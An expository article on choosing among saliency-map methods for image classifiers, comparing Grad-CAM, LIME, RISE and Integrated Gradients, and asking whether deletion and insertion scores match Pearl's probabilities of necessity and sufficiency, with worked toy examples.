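# Can causal necessity and sufficiency scores rank visual explanation methods?

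## Background: saliency maps and the problem of choosing among them

A saliency map gives each pixel of a picture a score for its importance to one output of an image classifier. Researchers and engineers use these maps to find out why a classifier gave a picture a particular label, and usually view them as coloured overlays, with red over the most important pixels. Many explanation methods produce saliency maps, and they often mark different pixels in the same picture, so anyone who wants to rely on a map has to choose a method first. A common way to choose is to remove or reveal the marked pixels, record how the classifier's output changes, and rank the methods by the result. Papers present this as a causal test of whether the marked pixels were necessary or sufficient for the classifier's decision.

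### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns one number for each category it has learned. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the classifiers in this literature, has 1,000 categories, so a classifier trained on it returns 1,000 numbers. These raw class scores can take any value, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For a class $c$ with score $y_c$, the probability is

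$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has only three classes and gives a picture a score of 5 for "husky", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat". These scores give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If a change to the picture raises the wolf score to 5 but not the husky score, the husky probability drops to just under 50%. The usual tests of saliency maps measure the probability of a class, which can fall either because the picture has lost evidence for that class or because it has gained evidence for a rival.

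Each saliency map is specific to one class as well as one picture. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) show a photograph of several sheep to which ResNet50, a widely used network, also assigned the label "cow". Their map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, and they suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

Saliency maps can help researchers find and fix a model's faults. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, but it reached only 82% accuracy on a balanced test set. Their maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. A map that wrongly highlighted the stethoscope would have misled them about the cause of the errors.

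### How the main methods make their maps

Grad-CAM, the method behind the doctor and nurse maps, works inside a convolutional network, which passes the picture through layers of learned filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a small grid with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how much a small change in each cell of the last layer's feature maps would change the class score before the softmax. It averages these values within each feature map to get that map's weight. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero. It is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the network VGG), so software enlarges it to the size of the picture.

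A plain average favours patterns that cover a large area. In the toy example in *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017), feature maps with 15, 4 and 2 active cells out of 80 receive weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts of the object fade from the result. Grad-CAM++ instead gives each cell its own weight and counts only positive responses, which helps when a picture holds several objects of one class or when the map should cover a whole object.

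Integrated Gradients starts from a black image $x'$ and gradually fades in the real picture $x$. At every point along the way it takes the gradient of the classifier's output $F$ with respect to each pixel value, and it adds these gradients up:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that the values for all pixels sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output for the picture minus the output for the black image.

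LIME needs no access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the picture into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and grey out random subsets. They record the classifier's probability for each altered picture, then fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which superpixels remain, giving more weight to pictures closer to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its saliency.

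RISE also treats the network as a closed box. It multiplies the picture $I$ by thousands of random masks $M$, each of which keeps some regions and dims the others to black, and it records the class probability $f$ for every masked picture. The saliency of a pixel $\lambda$ is the expected output over the masks that keep this pixel:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(I \odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

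Here $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In practice, RISE adds up the masks, each weighted by the probability that the classifier returned for the masked picture, and divides by the number of masks times the average mask value. Petsiuk and colleagues drew masks of 7 by 7 cells, kept each cell with probability one half, and enlarged the masks smoothly to 224 by 224 pixels. They used 4,000 masks per picture for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The smooth enlargement leaves many pixels partly dimmed, so the formula, which is written for masks that either keep or remove each pixel, describes the computation only approximately.

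### Why the maps disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much popular methods differ. For a ResNet-18 network trained on ImageNet, they ranked each image's pixels by saliency under each method and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

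The same study found a correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an output among superpixels. This agreement deserves less weight than it seems to, because both methods fit a linear model to images with missing superpixels, and a modest number of superpixels leaves far less room for disagreement than the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the size of the units contributes much to the contrast with pixel-level methods.

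Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 said they often encountered such disagreement in their work. In a separate survey, 86% of responses showed that the respondent either used an arbitrary rule to resolve it, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

Much of the disagreement follows from how the methods work. Grad-CAM measures how sensitive a score is to the last layer of filters, Integrated Gradients divides the change in score between a black image and the input among the pixels, and RISE averages outputs under random masking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they explain the same output, start from the same baseline and alter the picture in the same way. Otherwise they compute different quantities and shouldn't be expected to agree. Users may also be asking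 different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" call for different maps. Fur texture, for example, may separate the two breeds without explaining why the picture shows a dog and not a cat.

Taking a vote among the methods would not help much, because methods that agree closely can all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes. Strong disagreement about an image is still a reason to distrust any single map.

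### Faithful maps and plausible maps

There is also no known correct map to compare against. People can draw a box around the dog in a photograph, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence a classifier relies on is internal and may not match the region a person annotated. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a classifier may label a car partly by the road beneath it. Comparing the map with a box around the car would then penalise the map for correctly marking the road.

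Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that this comparison confuses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. They wrote about language systems, but the same distinction applies to images.

A saliency map can be convincing without being faithful to the classifier, as an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. It therefore classified a husky photographed on snow as a wolf. A saliency map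 for that mistake could highlight either the animal's muzzle and ears or the snow. Most people would find the first map more convincing, since they would look at the muzzle and ears themselves, but the second is faithful to the classifier. LIME produced a map of the second kind.

Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without maps and later with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that a faithful map can correct a person's opinion, but little evidence about whether people can recognise one, because the students never saw a misleading map for comparison.

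*LIMEtree* (2020) points out that replacing each snowy patch with its average colour produces an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow, so the classifier's output may hardly change even where snow matters. The evidence that this classifier relies on snow does not depend on any map, since Ribeiro and colleagues chose its training pictures and watched its answers on 60 others. Users of ordinary classifiers rarely have such independent evidence.

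Asking people which saliency map is more faithful does not solve the problem of choosing among them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could tell which map was right would already understand the model and would not need the map.

### Removing and revealing pixels

The remaining option is to experiment on the classifier. We can blank out the snow in the husky picture and run the classifier again, or keep the snow and blank out everything else. Pixels are necessary if removing them changes the decision, and sufficient if the decision stays the same when only they are left. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) links necessity and sufficiency to these two standard tests, though the formal definitions from the study of causation require more. The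 same pixels can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if snow lies on both sides of the husky, either side alone might be enough for the classifier to choose "wolf", in which case neither side is necessary.

Every such experiment needs a fill, often called the baseline, which is the colour or texture that replaces the removed pixels. A poor fill can hide an effect, as the snowy mosaic shows, and a harsh one such as solid black can create an effect, because the resulting image is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

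In 2016, before the scores now in use were introduced, Selvaraju and colleagues created a reference for faithfulness by covering patches of each picture in turn and measuring how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 pictures, Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with these measurements, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. The comparison supports that order, but even Grad-CAM's correlation is weak.

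Petsiuk and colleagues turned removal into two scores. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are removed from the picture, most important first. A low score means the probability fell early, which researchers read as a sign of necessity. The insertion score is the average class probability as pixels are added to an empty or blurred image in the same order, and researchers read a high score as a sign of sufficiency. Both remain the usual scores in 2026. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report them as their measure of faithfulness but concede that the altered pictures are unlike anything the model has seen. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) applies them to 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, with the blurred fill from the RISE paper.

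According to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests that erase the most relevant parts of an input assume that some parts matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption. An image with snow on both sides of a husky violates independence, because the effect of removing the snow on one side depends on whether the snow on the other side is still there.

Such a test ranks methods. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion scores of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and insertion scores of 0.727, 0.694 and 0.677. RISE comes first on both. This may mean that RISE's maps are closer to what the network used. But RISE builds its maps by blacking out parts of a picture and recording the class probability, and the deletion test does much the same thing, so some of RISE's advantage may come from that similarity.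 A year earlier, Sundararajan and colleagues had met a more general form of this problem. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the side effects of altering a picture from faults in the model or the explanation method, so they designed Integrated Gradients from axioms.

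## Deciding which causal claim is being tested

Someone who reads RISE's deletion and insertion scores might report that the pixels it highlights are more necessary and more sufficient for the classifier's decision than those Grad-CAM highlights. In logic, "necessary" and "sufficient" describe which parts of a statement must be true for the whole to be true, but in Judea Pearl's theory of causation they stand for probabilities that depend on how often each situation arises. The usual scores are closer to the logical meaning and can differ widely from Pearl's probabilities.

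### Necessity and sufficiency in logic

A condition is necessary for a statement if the statement fails without it, and sufficient if the statement holds whenever the condition does. Each part of "A and B" is necessary but not sufficient, while each part of "A or B" is sufficient but not necessary. In longer statements, a single part may be neither. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "(A and B) or (C and D)", where no single letter is necessary or sufficient, but the pairs "A and B" and "C and D" are each sufficient.

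Single pixels are usually in this position too, so Wang and colleagues grade whole orderings of conditions. An ordering is better for necessity if removing conditions from the top makes the statement fail sooner, and better for sufficiency if adding them from the top makes it hold sooner. The deletion and insertion scores apply the same idea to pixel orderings, using a class probability instead of true or false.

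Their toy classifier shows why both scores are needed. It returns the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and ignores a third feature, $x_3$. All three features start at 1, and removing one sets it to 0.

| Order, most important first | Output after each removal | Output after each addition |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

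Removal gives the same result whether the useless $x_3$ comes first or second. Addition penalises an order for starting with $x_3$, but not for placing $x_3$ ahead of $x_2$.

On 9,600 ImageNet images and the network VGG16, no method scored best on both necessity and sufficiency. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, did relatively well on necessity, and Grad-CAM did relatively well on sufficiency. Which score matters more depends on the use. Suppose a stop-sign classifier relies on the pole. If the pole is necessary, the classifier will miss signs that have no pole, and if the pole is sufficient, it will report a sign when there is only a bare pole. Wang and colleagues consider a missed sign more dangerous, so they would choose a method with a good necessity score for this classifier.

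If A is logically necessary for B, then B is logically sufficient for A. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that this does not hold for causes. Oxygen is necessary for a fire, so we can infer from a fire that oxygen was present, but the fire did not produce the oxygen.

### Pearl's three probabilities

In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), Pearl considers a cause that is present ($x$) or absent ($x'$) and an outcome that occurs ($y$) or does not ($y'$). A subscript marks an intervention, so $y_x$ means that the outcome would occur if someone made the cause present, and $y'_{x'}$ means that it would not occur if someone made the cause absent.

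The probability of necessity is

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

In words: given that the cause and the outcome both occurred, how likely is it that the outcome would have failed without the cause?

The probability of sufficiency is

$$PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

In words: given that neither the cause nor the outcome occurred, how likely is it that the outcome would have occurred with the cause?

The joint probability of necessity and sufficiency has no such starting condition:

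$$PNS = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'})$$

In words: how likely is it that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it?

Pearl argues that an explanation should take account of both necessity and sufficiency. If only necessity mattered, the oxygen in a room would explain every fire there. If only sufficiency mattered, a shot that killed someone from 1,000 metres could not explain the death, because shots from that distance rarely hit.

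He also proves that PS does not change when we add an independent second cause of the outcome, and that PN does not change when we add an independent condition that can block the outcome.

### A worked example with two features

Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are independent and each present half the time, so their four combinations are equally likely. One classifier returns 1 when at least one feature is present, and the other returns 1 only when both are. The table gives each classifier's output without intervention, and then with $x_1$ set to 1 or to 0 and $x_2$ left unchanged.

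| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | "or" | "or", $x_1$ set to 1 | "or", $x_1$ set to 0 | "and" | "and", $x_1$ set to 1 | "and", $x_1$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For "or", PN uses the bottom two rows, where $x_1$ is present and the output is 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 changes the output in one of them, so PN is 0.5. PS uses only the top row, where $x_1$ is absent and the output is 0. Setting $x_1$ to 1 changes that output, so PS is 1.

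For "and", only the bottom row has $x_1$ present and an output of 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 changes the output there, so PN is 1. The top two rows have $x_1$ absent and an output of 0, and setting $x_1$ to 1 changes the output in one of them, so PS is 0.5.

PNS is the share of all rows in which the output is 1 with $x_1$ and 0 without it. For "or" these are the two rows without $x_2$, and for "and" the two rows with it, so PNS is 0.5 in both cases. An identity in Tian and Pearl (2000), *Probabilities of Causation*, confirms the arithmetic:

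$$PNS = P(x,y)\,PN + P(x',y')\,PS$$

This gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 for "or" and 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for "and".

Ranking by PNS alone therefore loses the important distinction between sufficiency and necessity. $x_1$ is sufficient in the "or" classifier, although $x_2$ can replace it, and necessary in the "and" classifier, although it is not enough by itself.

The values also depend on how common $x_2$ is, even when the classifier stays the same. If $x_2$ is present 90% of the time, the PN of $x_1$ under "or" falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and its PS under "and" rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

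### Why a classifier is an easy case

Pearl's probabilities are hard to obtain in medicine, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without an exposure. Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone cannot determine their exact values, even if no hidden factor influences both cause and outcome. The data often give only an upper and a lower limit.

Two more toy classifiers illustrate the difficulty. The first returns 1 when exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is present, and the second ignores $x_1$ and returns $x_2$. In both, the output is 1 half the time with $x_1$ and half the time without it, and an experimenter who assigned $x_1$ at random would find the same frequencies. Yet the PN of $x_1$ is 1 in the first classifier and 0 in the second. Given only these frequencies, Tian and Pearl's formulas allow any PN between 0 and 1.

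Access to the classifier removes the problem. We hold $x_2$ fixed, run the classifier with and without $x_1$, and see whether the output changes. Pearl's general recipe for a counterfactual is to infer the background conditions from the evidence, change the cause, and work out the new outcome. For an image classifier, the picture contains all the background conditions, and one more run of the network gives the new outcome. Hidden common causes can't bias the comparison either, because the experimenter sets the pixels.

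This holds only if the same input always gives the same output. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption and excludes networks that draw random parameters for each prediction.

### What the classifier does not supply

Pearl's probabilities need a distribution over contexts as well as a rule that turns causes into outcomes. A trained network provides only the rule. The contexts could be the photographs in a test set, copies of one photograph with random parts covered, or one photograph with many different fills. Each choice gives a different probability, just as each frequency of $x_2$ did above.

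Some choices of causal claim leave a score undefined. In a model of bank loans, *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) finds a PN of 0.90 for the bad credit of an applicant, Bob, and 0 for his gender. The PS of his gender is undefined because its definition starts from a woman with bad credit who received the loan, and that case has zero probability in the model. The PS of marked pixels in an image is also undefined if the classifier still returns "husky" in every context where those pixels are absent, because there is no case from which to compute it.

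A second gap is the meaning of "absent". In the toy examples a feature is either there or not, but a pixel always has some colour. Wang and colleagues concede that a missing feature has no exact equivalent in numeric models, and they call the usual substitute, a fixed baseline value, an imperfect analogy. A probability of necessity for image pixels therefore always depends on what replaces the removed pixels. If a classifier labels a snowy image "wolf", replacing the snow with black may change the label when replacing it with grass does not, or the reverse.

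#### One picture and one fill

A test on one picture with one fill measures a single intervention in a single context. Suppose a picture contains both $x_1$ and $x_2$. With the "or" classifier, removing $x_1$ doesn't change the output, so $x_1$ appears unnecessary, although its PN is 0.5. With the "and" classifier, adding $x_1$ to an empty picture doesn't change the output, so $x_1$ appears insufficient, although its PS is 0.5. The removal test uses only the bottom row of the table and the addition test only the top row, whereas Pearl's probabilities average over every row that meets their starting condition.

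A deletion score averages the results of removing more and more pixels, so it covers different amounts of removal, but the rest of the picture never varies independently. The class probability does not substitute for that variation. A softmax probability of 0.7 for "husky" is the classifier's output for one picture, not the share of contexts in which it would choose "husky".

A report can still make a precise causal claim about one picture, such as "Blurring these pixels changed the label from husky to wolf." With a large sample of pictures, it can also estimate a PN. Suppose we blur the tenth of each picture's pixels that one method ranks highest, and the label changes in 620 of 1,000 pictures. Then 0.62 is an estimate of a PN for which the cause is leaving the method's top tenth intact, the absence of the cause is blurring it, and the contexts are pictures like those in the sample.

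Sufficiency is harder to test. If we put the marked pixels back into the 620 blurred pictures whose label changed, we recover the original pictures and their labels, so the PS would be 1 for every method, however bad. To learn anything about sufficiency, we must place the marked pixels in other surroundings. The insertion test places them in an empty image, but a classifier might respond quite differently in other surroundings.

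#### Pixels, objects and features

People usually want to know whether snow, wheels or fur affect the class score, but the experiment changes pixel values. Blacking out a car's wheels removes the wheels, adds dark shapes with sharp edges and alters the car's outline. If the score drops, any of these changes may have caused it. A milder fill can remove too little, as with the snowy mosaic.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for time series such as heart recordings in *Beyond Sufficiency*. The recorded values mix several underlying factors, so intervening on them disturbs several factors at once and can produce a signal that no heart would produce. They therefore train a second model to represent the factors, change one factor there, let the change spread to the factors that depend on it, and turn the result back into a signal. This comes closer to the question people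 have in mind, but the answer then depends on how good the second model is.

Their main example also shows that whether a segment is enough for a prediction depends on what surrounds it. A classifier detects a heart attack from a raised segment in some leads, while a lowered segment often appears in the opposite leads. Ma and colleagues write that either segment alone can preserve the prediction, but that only masking the raised one changes it. Masking the raised segment leaves the lowered one in place, so both statements can be true only if the lowered segment is enough when filler surrounds it but not when the rest of the real recording does.

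### Scores that judge existing methods

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, turn necessity and sufficiency into two fractions of contexts. Their necessity, $\alpha$, is the fraction in which a feature value is a cause of the output, among contexts where the value and the output both occur. Their sufficiency is

$$\beta = \Pr(y = y^* \mid x_j \leftarrow a)$$

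which is how often the output is $y^*$ after someone sets feature $x_j$ to the value $a$. They take their notion of a cause from the theory of actual causality, which *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses to divide pictures into sufficient and necessary parts.

Unlike PS, $\beta$ does not start from cases where the outcome is absent, so it can be positive for a feature the classifier ignores. For a classifier that ignores $x_1$ and returns $x_2$, the $\beta$ of $x_1$ is 0.5 because the output is 1 half the time whatever the value of $x_1$, while Pearl's PS is 0.

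The score that Mothilal and colleagues use in practice removes much of this problem. They run a program that searches for altered inputs that change the prediction. For necessity, the program may change only the feature in question, and the score is the share of the requested inputs that it finds. For sufficiency, the program may change every other feature, and the score is how much this share drops compared with a search that may change all features. A feature that the classifier ignores should score about zero on both.

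They computed these scores for the three most important features according to LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on the same game theory as KernelSHAP), using 200 test cases from each of three tables about income and credit. On German-Credit, no top feature reached a necessity of 50%, and many were below 30%, while the features outside the top three together came close to 100%. Sufficiency was near zero on two of the tables.

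The result is a good reason not to read "important" as "necessary" or "sufficient", but it is weaker evidence that LIME and SHAP selected features poorly. German-Credit has 20 features, so the comparison was between one feature and 17. When the program must keep one feature fixed, it can still vary the other 19 to change the prediction, so almost any single feature would look insufficient. Single pixels would score far lower, which is why scores for pictures remove or keep many pixels at a time. The choice of search program also affects the result, because one of the two had trouble finding several distinct inputs for one table, and this raised the measured sufficiency.

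In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) evaluate LIME and SHAP without the search, using classifiers that predict whether a drilling site holds oil or gas. For necessity, they vary one feature and count how often the prediction changes. For sufficiency, they copy the feature's value from a reference case into cases with the opposite prediction and count how often the prediction switches to match the reference case. This sufficiency test is close to Pearl's PS because it starts from cases where the outcome is absent and covers many real contexts. LIME and SHAP sometimes ranked one feature above another that scored higher on necessity or sufficiency.

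*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also uses the two notions to test common explanation methods, and concludes that many do not reliably find necessary or sufficient features.

### Scores that generate explanations

Other researchers use such probabilities to produce explanations, so their definitions do not automatically give a ranking of methods. Watson and colleagues search for the smallest sets of features whose sufficiency exceeds a chosen threshold. They require the user to state the distribution of contexts, which most tests of saliency maps leave implicit. Their definitions are

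$$PS(c,y) = P(f(z)=y \mid c(z)=1), \qquad PN(c,y) = P(c(z)=1 \mid f(z)=y)$$

where $z$ is a case drawn from the contexts, $f$ is the classifier and $c(z)=1$ means that the case has the feature. If we treat the feature as a predictor of the output, PS is its precision and PN its recall. For the "or" classifier, three of the four rows have an output of 1 and two of these contain $x_1$, so this PN is 2/3, whereas Pearl's is 1/2. Watson and colleagues acknowledge the difference, and show that they can recover Pearl's quantities if they build the contexts from his counterfactual cases.

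Their method examines every subset of features, so they warn against applying it directly to images. They reduced each email in a spam dataset to about ten parts, such as sender and subject, which gives roughly a thousand subsets. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50176}$ subsets of pixels. Grouping the pixels into superpixels would reduce that number, but the causal claim being tested would then be about superpixels rather than individual pixels.

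*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applies the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to images with a method called FANS. The method addresses a weakness of tests on a single input, which can miss a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier returns 1 only if $x_1 - x_2$ exceeds 1, and all three of its features equal 1. Replacing any one of them with 0 leaves the output at 0, so $x_1$ looks as irrelevant as $x_3$, which the classifier ignores. FANS therefore also perturbs similar inputs, where changing $x_1$ can alter the output but changing $x_3$ never does.

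In FANS, the cause is the perturbation of some pixels and the outcome is a change in the prediction. This reverses the usual terms, because most other authors would call pixels necessary if perturbing them is sufficient to change the prediction. FANS generates saliency values, and Chen and colleagues compare it with other methods on separate measures of faithfulness. On one of these, which removes features step by step, FANS scored 74.5 on MNIST's handwritten digits, against 73.3 for Integrated Gradients, and 63.6 against 63.5 on CIFAR10's small photographs.

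Ma and colleagues also generate explanations. They compare a recording that keeps only the marked segments with one that removes only those segments, and they fill the missing segments with random draws from values typical of the training data. This supplies a distribution, but their comparison changes the unmarked segments too, whereas Pearl changes only the cause. This can affect the scores greatly. If we mark $x_1$ in a case where both features are present, their formulas give the "or" classifier a PN of 0 and an undefined PS, compared with Pearl's values of 0.5 and 1.

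The regional method of Chen, Liang and colleagues searches for a region $A$ of inputs and a region $B$ of outputs such that inputs inside $A$ lead to $B$ and inputs outside $A$ do not. They estimate PNS by drawing $m$ inputs from inside $A$ and $m$ from outside, then multiplying the share of inside inputs that lead to $B$ by the share of outside inputs that do not. Because the two samples are separate, the estimate never compares the same context with and without the cause. It still agrees with Pearl's value of 0.5 for the "or" and "and" classifiers. For the classifier that ignores $x_1$, the estimated PNS of $x_1$ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whereas Pearl's value is 0.

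Chen and colleagues also tested how many samples the estimate needs. With one input from each side, even wrong regions could reach a high PNS, and the estimate peaked at the right region only with more samples. The toy classifier shows why, since the estimate from a single pair of inputs can only be 0 or 1, and a feature that the classifier ignores gets a perfect score a quarter of the time.

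## Computing deletion and insertion scores

Deletion and insertion scores, unlike Pearl's probabilities, don't require a distribution over contexts. Each score uses one picture, one pixel order and one fill for the missing pixels, and averages the class probability as pixels are removed (deletion) or added (insertion) step by step. This makes the scores easy to compute, but small choices in the procedure change them, and the two scores can rank the same two maps in opposite orders.

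### The procedure

1. Choose a class $c$, normally the one the classifier predicts, and compute a saliency map for it.
2. Sort the pixels from most to least important and divide this pixel order into $K$ groups of equal size.
3. For deletion, start from the original picture and replace one group after another with the fill, most important first. For insertion, start from an image that is all fill and put the original pixels back, most important first.
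4. Record the probability of class $c$ before the first step and after every step, which gives $K+1$ values.
5. Average these values.

Let $T_k$ be the pixels in the first $k$ groups, $P$ all the pixels, and $x_S$ the image in which the pixels in $S$ keep their original values and fill covers the rest. Then

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} p_c\big(x_{P\setminus T_k}\big), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} p_c\big(x_{T_k}\big)$$

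To rank explanation methods, we average each method's scores over many pictures.

Most papers call these scores the area under the curve (AUC) because they plot the probability against the share of pixels removed or added. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows that joining the points with straight lines, instead of adding up the values, changes the area by an amount that depends only on the first and last values. Those two values are the same for every pixel order, so both calculations rank methods identically if the number of steps is the same.

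In one of their examples, an Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of an albatross has a deletion score of 0.27. They take this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. That is exact only if the predicted probability stays at 1 until that point and then drops immediately to 0. A curve that drops to 0.27 at the first step and stays there would have almost the same score.

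### Settings that change the numbers

**Step size.** Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, describe the usual choice as $N$ pixels per step for an $N$ by $N$ image, or 224 steps at the standard size. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps of about 500 pixels. If the probability never rises during deletion, 100 steps bring the straight-line area within 0.005 of its value for single-pixel steps. The gap between methods can be smaller than this. LIME and Grad-CAM differed by only 0.0015 on deletion in the RISE paper, so every method in a comparison needs the same steps.

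LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same saliency, and Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so tied pixels need an ordering rule. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* orders them row by row, which removes a LIME superpixel from the top down. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) instead works at the resolution of the map and blacks out the whole image square for one map cell at each step.

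Gomez and colleagues also divide each curve by its highest value before computing the area, which can change which map scores better. Suppose deletion gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 with one map and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1 with another. The plain averages are 0.40 and 0.53, so the first map is better. Dividing by the highest values, 0.6 and 0.9, changes the averages to 0.67 and 0.59. The second map then scores better, even though removing the pixels it ranks as most important raised the class probability. Dividing by the probability for the original picture avoids this problem because that value is the same for both maps.

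Deletion and insertion scores are not comparable across networks. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the scores are better for ResNet50 than for VGG16 because ResNet50 is the better classifier. For RISE, however, ResNet50 has a better insertion score (0.727 against 0.666) but a worse deletion score (0.108 against 0.098). A network that generally returns higher probabilities would produce this pattern whatever the quality of the maps. Hama and colleagues partly remove this effect by subtracting the average of the first and last outputs from the score.

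Published rankings can conflict even when they use the same network and dataset. On VGG16 and ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion scores of 0.098 for RISE and 0.109 for Grad-CAM. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured 0.119 and 0.110 in *SUNY*, which put Grad-CAM ahead. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the two papers, which suggests that the teams ran RISE differently. Xuan and colleagues also used only pictures that the network had classified correctly.

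### Why deletion and insertion can disagree

Deletion removes the pixels ranked most important first and shows whether the classifier can do without them. Insertion adds those pixels first. If missing pixels are filled the same way, this produces the same images as removing the least important pixels first, in reverse order, so insertion shows whether the classifier can do without the lowest-ranked pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls the two removal orders "most relevant first" and "least relevant first".

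The term "deletion score" has more than one definition. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove that the insertion score equals 1 minus the deletion score when both use the same fill. Their deletion curve removes the least important pixels first and measures how far the output has moved from the original, so it is the insertion curve in reverse. The identity does not hold for the deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues.

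The two scores can be far apart. For example, a picture might have four patches, A, B, C and D, and the classifier might return a probability of 0.9 if A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise.

| Pixel order | Probabilities during deletion | Deletion score | Probabilities during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 |
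| ACDB | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 |
| CABD | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.58 |

ABCD has the best possible score on both tests. Of the other two orders, CABD scores better on deletion and ACDB on insertion.

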